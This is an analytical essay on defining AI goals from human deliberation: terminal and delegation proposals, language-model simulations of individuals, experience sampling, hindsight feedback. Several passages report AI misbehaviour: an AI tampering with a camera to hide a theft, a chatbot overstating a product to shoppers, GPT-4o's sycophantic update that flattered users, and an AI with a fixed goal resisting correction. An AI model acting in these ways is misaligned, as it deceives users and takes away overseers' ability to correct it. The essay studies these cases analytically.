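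Another person's report predicts a reaction better than imagination does whenever people's reactions resemble one another more than they resemble what people imagined. Suppose, for illustration, that two women's enjoyment of the same date has a correlation of 0.5, and a woman's imagined and actual enjoyment have a correlation of 0.3. The other woman's rating would then account for 25% of the variation in enjoyment (0.5²), and imagining the date would account for 9% (0.3²).

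This is encouraging for terminal proposals, because a rating takes very little text. The women could predict how much they would like the date without experiencing it or even knowing much about it. A deliberator could similarly use reports to correct his own imagination, which might have helped the women who wrongly predicted how they would react to a harassing interviewer.

But reports are most useful to readers who resemble the people who wrote them. The participants were students judging brief events that most of them would experience in similar ways. If the man's attachment to his sister is unusual, a thousand reports about brothers and sisters will pull his estimate towards the average. The ratings also measured enjoyment, and people value many things they don't enjoy, such as sitting with a dying parent. On Paul's argument, a delighted new parent also judges parenthood by preferences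 that the child has already changed. The reader learns that people who become parents tend to be glad of it, but still has to decide whether that kind of gladness should count.

### Centuries in a quiet room

The deliberator needs time for all this reading. Gwern reports that Loeb objected to ideal advisers partly because learning enough would take lifetimes. Christiano's 2012 construction lets the modelled person think for centuries, but that much time alone could change the person.

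Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI alignment, compares people to machine-learning systems, which can fail badly on inputs unlike those they were trained on. People formed their moral judgement in families, jobs and quarrels, so it might fail in situations unlike these. Dai also suspects that people's deeper principles settle few of their moral views, and that much depends on their surroundings, especially on what earns status in their groups. If he is right, taking the man away from other people gives him new surroundings rather than uncovering what he thinks underneath, and the only people left for him to impress may be copies of himself.

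A rival proposal criticises Christiano's construction for simulating the whole person, biases included. The emulations might grow wiser, but they might also keep their moral blind spots, slowly go mad, or turn into people whose values no longer reflect the original person's. The rival proposal would extract only the standards people appeal to when they reason about what they ought to do, and work out what follows from those.

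This would avoid the strain of spending centuries in a room, but somebody would have to separate the brain's reasoning from its biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that behaviour can't show which is which. The rival proposal separates them partly by interpreting the brain as charitably as possible, which relies on an assumption about what counts as thinking well. The objection to terminals is also a reason to keep the whole person, because a method that discards biases might discard the habit of taking the smallest piece too.

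The philosopher David Enoch, quoted by Gwern, compares a favourable environment for deliberation to a fresh watch battery. People change the battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a fresh battery would be pointless. Likewise, a favourable environment makes sense only if the deliberator could get something wrong, and then the designers need evidence that a quiet room makes him more accurate.

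That evidence will be hard to find, since nobody has ever observed a person who reflected for centuries. Long solitary confinement harms many prisoners, but prisoners don't choose their confinement and can't talk to copies of themselves. Monks and scholars who sought solitude are a more favorable comparison, though they returned to other people or died within a few decades.

QACI avoids the danger that the individual will drift, because no user spends more than a day in the room and he arrives each time with the same memories of dinners, arguments and friends. Only the text carries over from one day to the next. If a user feels uneasy about a conclusion and can't say why, the unease is gone the next morning unless he wrote it down. The notes can therefore still drift over thousands of days, and the only check on them is a fresh reader each day.

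### Handing the decision to tomorrow's self

A deliberator who doesn't trust himself to finish the job could write a procedure that leaves most of it to people living ordinary lives. Christiano later developed indirect normativity in this direction. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that everything looks normal. They mainly discuss how to train such an AI to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there. In an appendix, they assume this problem is solved and consider how a person could use the answers to define a utility function.

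The procedure works roughly as follows.

1. The AI considers the possible worlds that its actions could lead to. The person asks it questions about people in those worlds, who will usually be versions of themselves a day later.
2. The person picks the one whose decisions they would most trust, called *H*₁. If one version has eaten and another missed a meal because of something the AI did, the person will probably pick the one who ate.
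3. *H*₁ picks *H*₂ in the same way, *H*₂ picks *H*₃, and so on for a long time. The AI predicts what each of them would say.
4. The AI chooses the action that the last of them would like best.

The person today only has to judge whether the next day went well. Judgements about the distant future fall to later delegates, who will have had time to learn what matters. Anyone in the chain can also choose someone else they consider wiser.

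Christiano worried mainly that an AI might be unable to reason about a definition as abstract as the 2012 version, which depends on what a program would return after running for an enormously long time. He also wanted to rely less on hypothetical people very unlike any who exist. In the new version, the delegates live in the real world under the AI's protection, and ideally they couldn't tell from their lives that they were hypothetical. The AI doesn't have to predict their eventual conclusions in detail. Christiano and colleagues expect it to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait for them to work out what they want.

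This answers much of the objection. The man keeps going to dinner, where the table and the other guests still trigger his habits. If the AI arranged a life in which he always ate alone, he could notice what he was missing and complain, even if he had never thought to write it down.

He still chooses between tomorrow's selves by asking questions about them, so Sobel's doubts about reports apply to that choice. They matter less here, because the man knows a good deal about what his own days are like. Slow changes are harder to catch. If his concern for strangers weakened by 0.1% a day, he would never notice the difference from one day to the next, but after ten years only about 2.6% of it would be left (0.999³⁶⁵⁰). Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could add up in this way, but answer that people already run this risk, since everyone's choices affect who they will be tomorrow.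 The answer is fair as long as the AI doesn't make people's lives change faster than they otherwise would.

Someone could also cause such a change on purpose. In one of the report's examples, a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows a person a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, the person devotes their life to making paperclips and can find nothing wrong with the reasoning that led them to do so. As a defence, the report proposes looking at other versions of the person, who saw different advertisements and whose lives had looked just as good beforehand. Almost all of them think a world full of paperclips would be bad, so the AI should distrust the version who wants one.

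But the majority can also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine that most mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, in ways too subtle for an observer to detect. The few versions who breathed normal air would then be the exceptions, and following the majority would mean following the mad versions. They therefore add a presumption in favour of conditions like those people are adapted to, which an AI could follow without understanding how the wrong air affects people. The same presumption counts against centuries in a closed room, and would be a reason not to be reassured by agreement among a thousand copies who have lived in such rooms.

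Dai raised two doubts about the new version. First, the chain of delegates might lead into worlds so unlikely that the AI would have had no other reason to learn to predict them. He also asked how the last delegate, busy with their own life, could advise a person in the distant past unless somebody copied them into a virtual room and explained the situation, which would bring back the strange circumstances Christiano wanted to avoid.

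Christiano answered that he would prefer to ask people only what they want for their own future. If the AI found that it couldn't give later people what they wanted, it would go back and choose a different action at the start. He conceded that this might not fully work. A delegate who came to see something in their past as a mistake might keep quiet about it, because undoing it would mean that they never existed. Someone at a terminal in a closed room has no life in that world to protect, so they may answer more honestly on this point.

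## What models trained on text reproduce of human decisions

In Christiano's 2012 construction, the person at the terminal can reflect only with the memories and habits he gets from a model fitted to a typed record. Nobody could build such a model in 2012, but language models, which learn to continue text by training on huge amounts of it, now make a rough version possible. Researchers give a language model a record of a particular person, instruct it to answer as that person would, and compare its answers with what the person actually says or does.

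These simulations are the closest thing to a working test of the objection's fourth premise, that nobody can recover from a record what the setting did not trigger. However, they are behavioural models, not emulations, and nobody claims that they are the shortest program that fits a record. They also start with a lot of information about people in general.

### Two hours of talk in a prompt

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. Each participant spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which read out questions about their life and opinions and generated follow-ups. For example, if someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about particular trails. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words.

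Participants then answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

To simulate a participant, the researchers prompted a language model with the person's interview transcript and up to four questions, and told it to imitate the person. Other simulations used the person's survey answers, or both the survey and the interview, with the answers to the target questions removed. The first version of the study used GPT-4o, but the figures here come from a revision that uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model.

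On the social survey, simulations built from basic facts such as age, gender and race matched 60.4% of people's answers. Using the interview raised this to 69.4%, and using the interview and survey together raised it to 72.8%. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their own answers.

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 makes the simulation look 92% as good as the person. But someone who always guessed the most common answer would match 59.3%, which is 75% as good by the same arithmetic, without knowing anything about anyone. A more informative score is the share of the gap that the simulation closes,

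(*s* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*)

where *s* is the simulation's result, *b* is the result of guessing the most common or average answer, and *t* is the person's result when answering again. The table applies this formula to the figures that Park and colleagues report.

| Measure | Guessing the most common or average answer | Interview and survey simulation | Same person two weeks later | Share of gap closed |
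|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey, answers matched | 59.3% | 72.8% | 79.5% | 67% |
| Personality, average error on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Economic games, average error on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.21 | none |

The first two rows count against a strict reading of the fourth premise. The interviews contained explicit answers to only about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant's mention of being enrolled in school suggests they may not have a supervisor at work. After the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, the interview simulations still matched 67.1% of answers.

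So a record can reveal things the person never said. But the survey answers were also statements made at a screen, much like those in the record. The games are a harder test, because people's choices affected how much they and others earned.

### Why the games were harder to predict

One of the five games was the dictator game. In the others, people decided whether to trust a partner, cooperate, or contribute to a common pot. The simulations with the richest records predicted these choices slightly less accurately than guessing the average choice for every person.

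Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show the values people express but not how those values affect their choices when money or reputation is at stake. That would support the fourth premise. But the record might contain the necessary information, and the language model might fail to use it.

Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers and choices. Its average error on the games was 0.24 when it had a person's answers from a two-hour interview and a long survey, and 0.25 when it had only their demographic details. Once the model had learned how people generally play, the interview and survey improved its predictions very little. This suggests that they lacked much of the relevant information, but the trained models predicted nearly the same choices for everyone, so they may have been bad at using any record of a person.

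The games are also an imperfect guide to everyday behavior. In London, people's choices in such games were a poor predictor of whether they would carry a stranger's boxes, so even a simulation that predicted every game choice correctly might not predict who would help. Several of the researchers have financial interests in companies that simulate people, although the result on games is unfavorable to such simulations.

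### Digital twins and new questions

Marketing researchers call a simulation of a particular person a "digital twin". *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and Gui, 2025) contains answers from 2,058 Americans to about 500 questions covering personality, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and many standard experiments. Each person spent an average of 2.4 hours answering them over four sessions.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered an earlier set of questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. The researchers also gave the language model GPT-4.1 each person's earlier answers and had it respond to the same new questions.

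Peng and colleagues calculated accuracy by dividing the average error by the length of the scale and subtracting the result from 1. The twins scored 0.748. If people's answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a program that always answered 50 would miss by 25 on average and score 0.75, so the comparisons with less informed simulations are more useful than the score itself.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
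|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Language model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Language model with about 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The second row shows how well the model does without a record, so the difference between it and the last row is what the record adds, which for accuracy is 0.014. Nearly all the twins' success came from what the model had already learned about people in general.

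The record helped more with telling people apart. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. If their twins both answer 3, each is wrong by one point. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still wrong by one point, but they put the two people in the right order, so the correlation improves while accuracy stays the same. But a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people.

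Park and colleagues' simulations captured individuals better than Peng and colleagues' digital twins did. Simulations given both the interview and the survey matched 73% of the real person's answers and 64% of the answers from a simulation with no personal information. The digital twins' answers were closer to the generic model's than to the person's.

Some of the difference may be because Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than GPT-4.1, although Peng and colleagues also tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and still got their best overall results from GPT-4.1, with a correlation of 0.23. The novelty of the questions may matter more. Park and colleagues removed questions that duplicated the interview, but people's other answers to the same social survey could still reveal a lot about the missing answers. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, often with newly invented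 materials. An AI acting on a terminal record would similarly have to apply it to situations that nobody had thought to ask about.

The twins' answers also correlated less with people's when one answer was more socially acceptable, apparently because the twins tended to give that answer. A person at a terminal may already have described themselves as kinder than they are, and the simulation could then make them seem kinder still.

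### Simulated people who reason too well

Language models also tend to predict that people will make better decisions than they do. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when the real people didn't, and their answers showed a stronger grasp of numbers. The twins also failed to reproduce two well-known effects of context on choice. In the attraction effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a clearly worse version of it is added. In the compromise effect, people favour an option when it falls between two extremes.

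A third effect is the default effect, people's tendency to stick with an option that someone has selected for them in advance. The twins showed a strong default effect in a famous experiment but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the model's training text probably included the famous experiment's published result. If so, the twins showed the effect when the training text covered the experiment, rather than whenever an option was preselected, as people tend to.

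Each twin's record included relevant examples in the person's answers to 48 questions from 16 experiments on heuristics and biases. A designer therefore can't assume that recording someone's heuristics in a few situations will make a simulation follow them in others.

Park and colleagues compared simulated people with real ones and measured eight kinds of distortion, such as answers that vary too little. Adding interviews and surveys to demographic facts reduced seven of these by between 46% and 64%, but did not reduce the eighth, a tendency to choose whatever earned the most money in the economic games. Training Qwen on other people's choices replaced this tendency with the opposite error of contributing too much.

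In these games, the more "rational" choice is the one that earns more, and someone who shares money with a stranger hasn't necessarily made a mistake. A simulation that chooses more "rationally" than the person it imitates therefore doesn't necessarily reason better, though a designer might welcome one that did. If a man's record doesn't show how he treats people face to face, a model with this tendency could portray him as selfish without evidence that he is.

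However, the model doesn't always fill gaps with selfish answers. On survey questions, Peng and colleagues' twins expressed more trust in other people and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare than the real participants did. The designer would have to know which tendency the model will show in each kind of situation.

### Centaur and its critics

Training a model on many people's choices is one way to correct its assumptions. *Centaur*, a project led by the cognitive scientist Marcel Binz and published in *Nature* in 2025, turned 160 psychology experiments into text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The researchers then fine-tuned an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the choices. They trained it only on the parts of the text that recorded people's responses, so that it wouldn't also learn to reproduce the instructions.

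The researchers tested Centaur on 10% of the participants in each experiment, whose data they had held back from training. They scored it by the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made, so lower is better. In the 2024 version of the paper, Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, since e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58 (56%), and psychologists' specialised models scored 0.56 (57%).

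Centaur also did well on some experiments outside its training data. In one, people played a familiar learning game with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships. In another, people chose between three options in a task that Centaur's training data included only with two. In this three-option task, Centaur assigned people's choices a typical probability of 66%, compared with 38% for a specialised model.

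This is good evidence that people's behavior in one laboratory task helps predict their behavior in another. But Centaur usually predicts someone's next choice from their earlier choices in the same experiment, which is easier than predicting how a man will treat his sister from what he typed about something else.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critique of the project, calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition because Centaur offers no mechanism for how people think. It adds that such a model would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not the data came from people. But Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices much better (64% correct) than an artificial player's (35%), so it had learned patterns specific to people. The critics can reply that with different training data it would have learned the artificial player's patterns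 instead.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly objects that a system which thinks and one which doesn't could get the same score if researchers compare only their outputs. The mechanism matters when a model has to predict behaviour in a new setting, though a designer who just wants accurate predictions might not care about it otherwise. Two models can agree on every choice in the laboratory even if one reproduces the process people use and the other relies on a shortcut that works only there.

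Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the basis for their digital twins, and it did worse than GPT. They caution that the older Llama model or the format of their questions may explain the result, so this isn't clear evidence that Centaur had learned shortcuts.

Language models have had more success with averages. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments that had 119,330 real participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies published after the model's training data ended. But according to the economist Steve Bickley, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The predictions are also about groups, while a terminal proposal depends on one person.

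### Predicting clicks instead of answers

Nearly all these scores compare a simulation with what people did in a survey, a questionnaire or an experiment on a screen, as is common in the field. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists ways researchers have checked simulated participants, including comparisons with the World Values Survey, the American Community Survey and a survey of open-source software contributors.

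A high score on a text-only test shows that a simulation reproduces people's behaviour in text. If a man gives money only when someone asks him in person, a simulation of him that refused every typed request would get a perfect score, whether or not it would give money when asked in person.

Jung and An (*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, 2026) compared models' predictions with what people did outside a study. They used records from Upworthy, a news site that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. The models had to pick the more popular headline in each of 2,892 pairs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

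| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Small language model, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked for its judgement | 72.1% |
| Simple word-based classifier, trained on earlier clicks | 69.4% |
| The same small language model, trained on earlier clicks | 86.5% |

In one pair, 1.20% of readers clicked "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree." Only 0.27% clicked an alternative that named Batman and ended with "What gives?" Both models that were simply asked picked the Batman headline. The small model tended to favour headlines with questions, although questions reduced clicks.

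Training the small model on behaviour thus improved predictions far more than switching to a much stronger model did, but the advantage varied with the behaviour. Training improved predictions of which short videos people would like by 20 percentage points. On another news site, it did no better than prompting a model with the reader's history. No method that used only text did much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

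Jung and An work for a company, and their paper is a preprint. They compared the clicks with models' answers, so the small model's failure doesn't show that readers would have predicted their own clicks badly. The Upworthy data covers crowds, not individual readers. People read the headlines on a screen, so the experiment tests whether answering a question about a choice resembles making it, but not what happens when another person is in the room.

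### What a decisive test would measure

Park and colleagues also cite work outside the laboratory, in which a model used a record of someone's everyday computer activity to predict what they later did on the computer. None of the studies described here tested the fourth premise. To do so, researchers would have to build a simulation from what someone types in a closed room and use it to predict what the same person does away from the screen.

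Such a test could borrow from the Barcelona study, in which students met a woman with a collecting bucket and didn't know she was part of the research. Before the meeting, each student would spend several hours answering questions at a terminal, and the researchers would fix the simulation's prediction for that student. They would then record how much the student gave. They would need about 200 students for a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. To measure more than generosity to collectors, they would also need other occasions, such as a shared meal or a rude remark about someone who had left the room.

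The score would again be the share of a gap that the simulation closed. The lower end would be the accuracy of the same language model without the student's record, so that the simulation got no credit for what the model had learned about people in general. The upper end would be how consistently the student behaved on similar occasions.

If the simulation built from typed answers did badly, the researchers could make a third prediction by giving the same model a record of the student's conduct on other face-to-face occasions. If this prediction was much better, they could blame the typed record. If it failed too, the problem might be the model, or the students' behaviour might vary too much for anyone to predict.

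The researchers should also separate the habits students had described from those they hadn't. If a man types that he always takes the smallest piece, a simulation that predicts he will do so at dinner has only repeated what he said. Predicting the habit from a record in which he never mentioned food would be much stronger evidence against the fourth premise.

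## Widening the setting, and what it costs

A designer who accepts the objection can still learn from a person. If a closed room doesn't show the decisions a person makes at the dinner table, the designer can record more of the person's life, ask better questions, or let people correct the result later. Most of these changes also introduce something that the room excluded.

### Recording decisions where people make them

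The most direct remedy is to follow people through ordinary days. In experience sampling, researchers prompt people at random moments, usually on a phone, and ask what they are doing or feeling. *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) followed 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, most of them students, for a week. They carried a device that beeped seven times a day, and at each beep they reported any desire they had felt in the past half hour, how much it conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it. In a random 60% of cases, they also reported where they were and whether anyone was with them.

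Nearly half of the 7,827 desires were for food, drink or sleep. The table shows Hofmann and colleagues' estimates of how often people acted on a desire.

| | No one else present | Other people present |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to resist | 26% | 18% |
| Didn't try to resist | 82% | 73% |

Other people's presence had a different effect when they were already indulging. People tried to resist a desire 28% of the time if someone around them was acting on the same desire, and 38% of the time otherwise.

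Yet the presence of other people made no detectable difference to how strong the desires were or how much they conflicted with people's goals. This partly supports the terminal proposals. If a man's values consist of what he wants and which of his wants he disapproves of, he may be able to report them from an empty room, and the main thing missing will be what he does about those wants. But unlike a wish for a snack, a wish to comfort a lost child usually arises only when the child is there. The researchers also didn't assign people to be alone or with others, so the two kinds of occasion may have differed in other ways.

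People who scored high on self-control tried to resist desires less often than others. Independent judges also rated the kinds of desire these people reported as less problematic, though the correlation was only −0.20. A likely explanation is that people with high self-control arrange their lives to avoid temptation. Someone in a closed room can't show their values this way, because the designer has chosen their surroundings.

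*Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014) used the same method to study right and wrong. The researchers prompted 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days. Participants said whether they had done, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour, and described it in their own words. They reported such an act in 29% of 13,240 responses. To classify these events, the researchers had to add honesty and self-discipline to the categories of an established theory of morality, and these two covered about one event in six. Everyday sampling can therefore reveal concerns that researchers had not thought to ask about.

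It can also show how one event affects the next. People who had benefited from someone's good deed were more likely than average to do one later that day. People who had done a good deed themselves were less likely to do another and more likely to do something they considered immoral. A typed dilemma usually doesn't include what happened earlier in the day.

However, participants averaged only about one moral event a day. A designer following one person would need more than three months to collect 100 events, and might never see a rare decision such as whether to move a parent into a care home. The reports may also be too flattering. Bollich (2015) warns that what people say about their moral behaviour is no substitute for measuring it. Prompting people can even change what they report. For example, a man asked to describe his dinner may notice for the first time that he took the smallest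 piece.

### Giving the simulated person a life

A designer could instead put the person in a simulated world with a kitchen, a job and a sister who comes to dinner. The simulated person could spend his mornings working out what is good and his evenings with other people. He would get hungry, be asked for things in person and see the consequences of his actions, which could trigger habits he had never mentioned.

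This works only if the model already has those habits. If the designer fitted it to typed text and it is wrong about how the man behaves at dinner, a simulated dinner will show only how the model behaves. The other simulated people have to be accurate too. A sister built from facts about sisters in general might not bring out what he feels for his own sister.

Another difficulty is whether to tell him that the world is simulated. If he knows, he also knows that no real guest will go hungry, much like someone in a virtual-reality trolley problem. If he doesn't know, somebody is deceiving him about his whole life, and he can't knowingly write instructions for the world outside the simulation. The designer could tell him at the end and then ask for his definition of the good, but he would be writing it just after learning that his family wasn't what he thought.

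### Who decides whether he gets hungry

Simulating a person's life also raises questions that look purely technical. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* treats some of them, such as whether to model hunger, as ethical. The essay considers a compromise in which the simulated person gets hungry but makes no decisions until he has eaten. That would be sensible if hunger only made him unfair to strangers. But if he is deciding how much it matters to relieve hunger, the compromise excludes his judgment when he understands hunger best.

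The same problem arises in deciding how long the simulation runs and whether it includes occasional crises to test him. According to the essay, Christiano's proposal replaces the question of what is right, which people have argued about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, about which they have little basis for an intuition.

A defender of a wider setting can reply that the designer of a narrow one has to answer these questions too. The designer of a text-only room must give the person a chair and regular meals, or simulate someone who never needs them. Leaving out hunger is as much a choice as including it. This argument undermines the idea that a bare room is neutral, but it doesn't show that a bare room is worse than a furnished one.

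The furnished room does involve more choices. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow 2²⁰, or more than a million, different environments. A designer could try a varied sample of them, some with hunger and some without, and compare the resulting utility functions. If the functions were nearly the same, those choices would matter little. The essay's author considers this possible, comparing the right function to a bright beacon that draws in travellers who have stopped on lower hills, but wouldn't bet the future on it. If the functions differed, somebody would still have to choose among them.

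Ordinary life seems the best default, because people formed their judgement there and the designer doesn't have to invent it. But a farmer and an office worker both lead ordinary lives, so the designer still has to choose whose life to simulate.

### Copying the brain

An accurate emulation would have the man's habits, recorded or not, but may be hard to make. *Human Minds are Fragile*, a forum essay, points out that small physical changes can greatly alter people's moral behaviour. Its examples include a small dose of LSD and damage to a region at the front of the brain, which can make people more willing to sacrifice one person for others. The essay suggests that describing a brain precisely enough to emulate it may be as difficult as teaching an AI values directly.

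A commenter on the essay replies that a computer would also malfunction if someone randomly changed its memory, yet this doesn't make an intact computer hard to predict. The commenter is right that a mind can be fragile and still be predictable. But copying a brain is likely to introduce errors, and another commenter notes that even specialists often can't predict how damage will affect a particular person. An emulation might therefore hold a normal conversation and still walk past a crying child whom the original would have helped.

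To find such an error, someone would have to compare the emulation with the person in many everyday situations. This would require much of the everyday recording that the emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, so a designer might settle for recording its activity. The recording could help explain a choice, for example by suggesting whether a job applicant kept quiet out of fear or indifference. But if the person lies in a scanner and reads from a screen, the setting is as narrow as before, and the designer only gets a more detailed record of how the person responds to reading.

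### Asking what people pay attention to

Another option is to keep the terminal but change the questions. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, and considers part of living well. Suppose someone is choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend. They check that it is open only because they need it to be. If they also look for a place quiet enough for a close conversation, that reflects something they care about.

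In the study, a chatbot based on GPT-4 asked 500 Americans how an AI should respond to one of three requests for help. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third asked what weapons rioters had used at the US Capitol. If a participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it, or asked them to describe a time when they had acted on that value. It then wrote an editable "values card" summarising what they paid attention to. The median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

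An interview like this might help the man at the terminal. If the chatbot asked about meals with other people, he might recall that he notices who hasn't eaten yet and how much food is left. A designer would learn more from this than from the word "generosity", and could use it to guide an AI in situations other than dinner.

Almost all participants (97%) ended up with a card, and 89% felt well represented by the process. This is encouraging, but people can sincerely endorse a summary that is wrong, as Wu's participants did when they defended answers they hadn't chosen. Klingefjord and colleagues also found that participants endorsed values from another scenario about as often (38.3%) as values from their own (38.2%). They take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards were too vague to fit one situation better than another.

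The study also tried to find which values people considered wiser. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone moving from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person had become wiser. One value, "Informed Autonomy", was the most common among participants who said they had considered or had an abortion, and it rose in the rankings as more people's judgements were added. So a method that consults many people may draw on experience that one person at a terminal lacks. But this is a single example, and a persuasive story could have influenced participants' judgements.

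An interview also has to start with the right situation. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that an interviewer could ask a person about infinitely many choices. An interviewer might discover that someone values integrity by asking when they would break a promise, but would already need some idea of integrity to think of that question. Everyday sampling could help by supplying the situations for an interviewer to ask about.

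### Waiting for the consequences

A person may answer even the right question too early. Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ratings given right after a conversation reward a chatbot for raising people's hopes.

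Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, which has a very high resolution. Buying a suitable one is worth 1 to her, and buying an unsuitable one is worth −1. One model has a 20% chance of being suitable, but a chatbot persuades her that the chance is 90%.

- Judged by her own expectations, the purchase is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.
- Judged by the real probabilities, it is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

A chatbot can raise the first number by exaggerating, but not the second. Liang and colleagues therefore show the judge a simulated outcome before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by misleading the shopper.

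Researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given with hindsight. In both cases, a language model played the shopper. They then tested the chatbots with 200 people in an imaginary online shop.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
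| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they found out what they had bought. A designer can use this remedy at a terminal by describing a choice's consequences in text before asking people to judge it. But the researchers had told participants what to look for, so everyone could check whether a purchase was a success, and people have no such checklist for a good life. Hindsight can also change what people value, as when a parent can no longer imagine preferring not to have had a child. And a simulation leaves out any consequences that its designer didn't think of or its model didn't generate.

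ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, provides a less controlled example. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

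Before the release, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days after the release started. It had changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. Still, the case shows that people can approve of a system in the moment while it is treating them badly. Someone at a terminal who has to approve a utility function before seeing its effects is in a similar position.

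### Leaving the decision open

OpenAI could undo its mistake because it could still replace the model. A designer could likewise treat the typed utility function as provisional and let living people correct the AI as they see what it does. If an AI served everyone's food in equal portions, the man might miss taking the smallest piece and ask for the old way back, without having had to predict at a terminal that he would miss it.

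This option covers more of the missing responses than any other, because the people making corrections have bodies and company and face real consequences. But they can correct only what they notice. If neighbours slowly stopped helping one another because an AI did it for them, people who compared each year with the one before might see nothing unusual. Some harm also can't be undone. OpenAI could restore the old model, but it couldn't take back advice that users had already followed.

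The AI must also accept correction. If it maximises a fixed function, it has a reason to prevent people from changing that function, because the change would lead to outcomes that score worse on the current function. The designer would have to make the AI treat objections as evidence about what it should pursue. The typed answer would then be a first guess, so the terminal would matter much less.

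### What a wider channel lets in

Outside the closed room, other people can interfere with the record. If the man's behaviour at dinner helps define an AI's goals, his guests have a reason to influence him. In the temptation study, people resisted less when someone around them was already indulging, and Hofmann and colleagues counted people on television and in advertisements too. Someone who wanted to change the record might only need to choose what the man saw. Living people who correct an AI are even more exposed to influence, because the AI can talk to them.

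Wider records also contain more behaviour that nobody would want an AI to copy. As Edelman and colleagues note, a person who puts their career before their relationships leaves the same record whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others. In *Moral punishment in everyday life*, Hofmann, Brandt and colleagues found that people's desire to punish was weaker when they were close to the wrongdoer and stronger when they were close to the victim. Most people would see this as loyalty in a friend but as corruption in a judge. The designer could delete doubtful entries, such as anything the man did while drunk, but would then be deciding which parts of his life count as evidence of his values.

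Widening the setting reduces privacy even if nobody misuses the data. A man at a terminal can choose what to type, but the participants in Würzburg reported desires for sex, alcohol and tobacco as they arose. Someone who provides a brain scan may not know what it reveals. Other people lose privacy too, because descriptions of everyday wrongdoing often concern a colleague or relative who never agreed to take part. A simulated life would need a detailed model of the man's sister, and his consent doesn't cover her.

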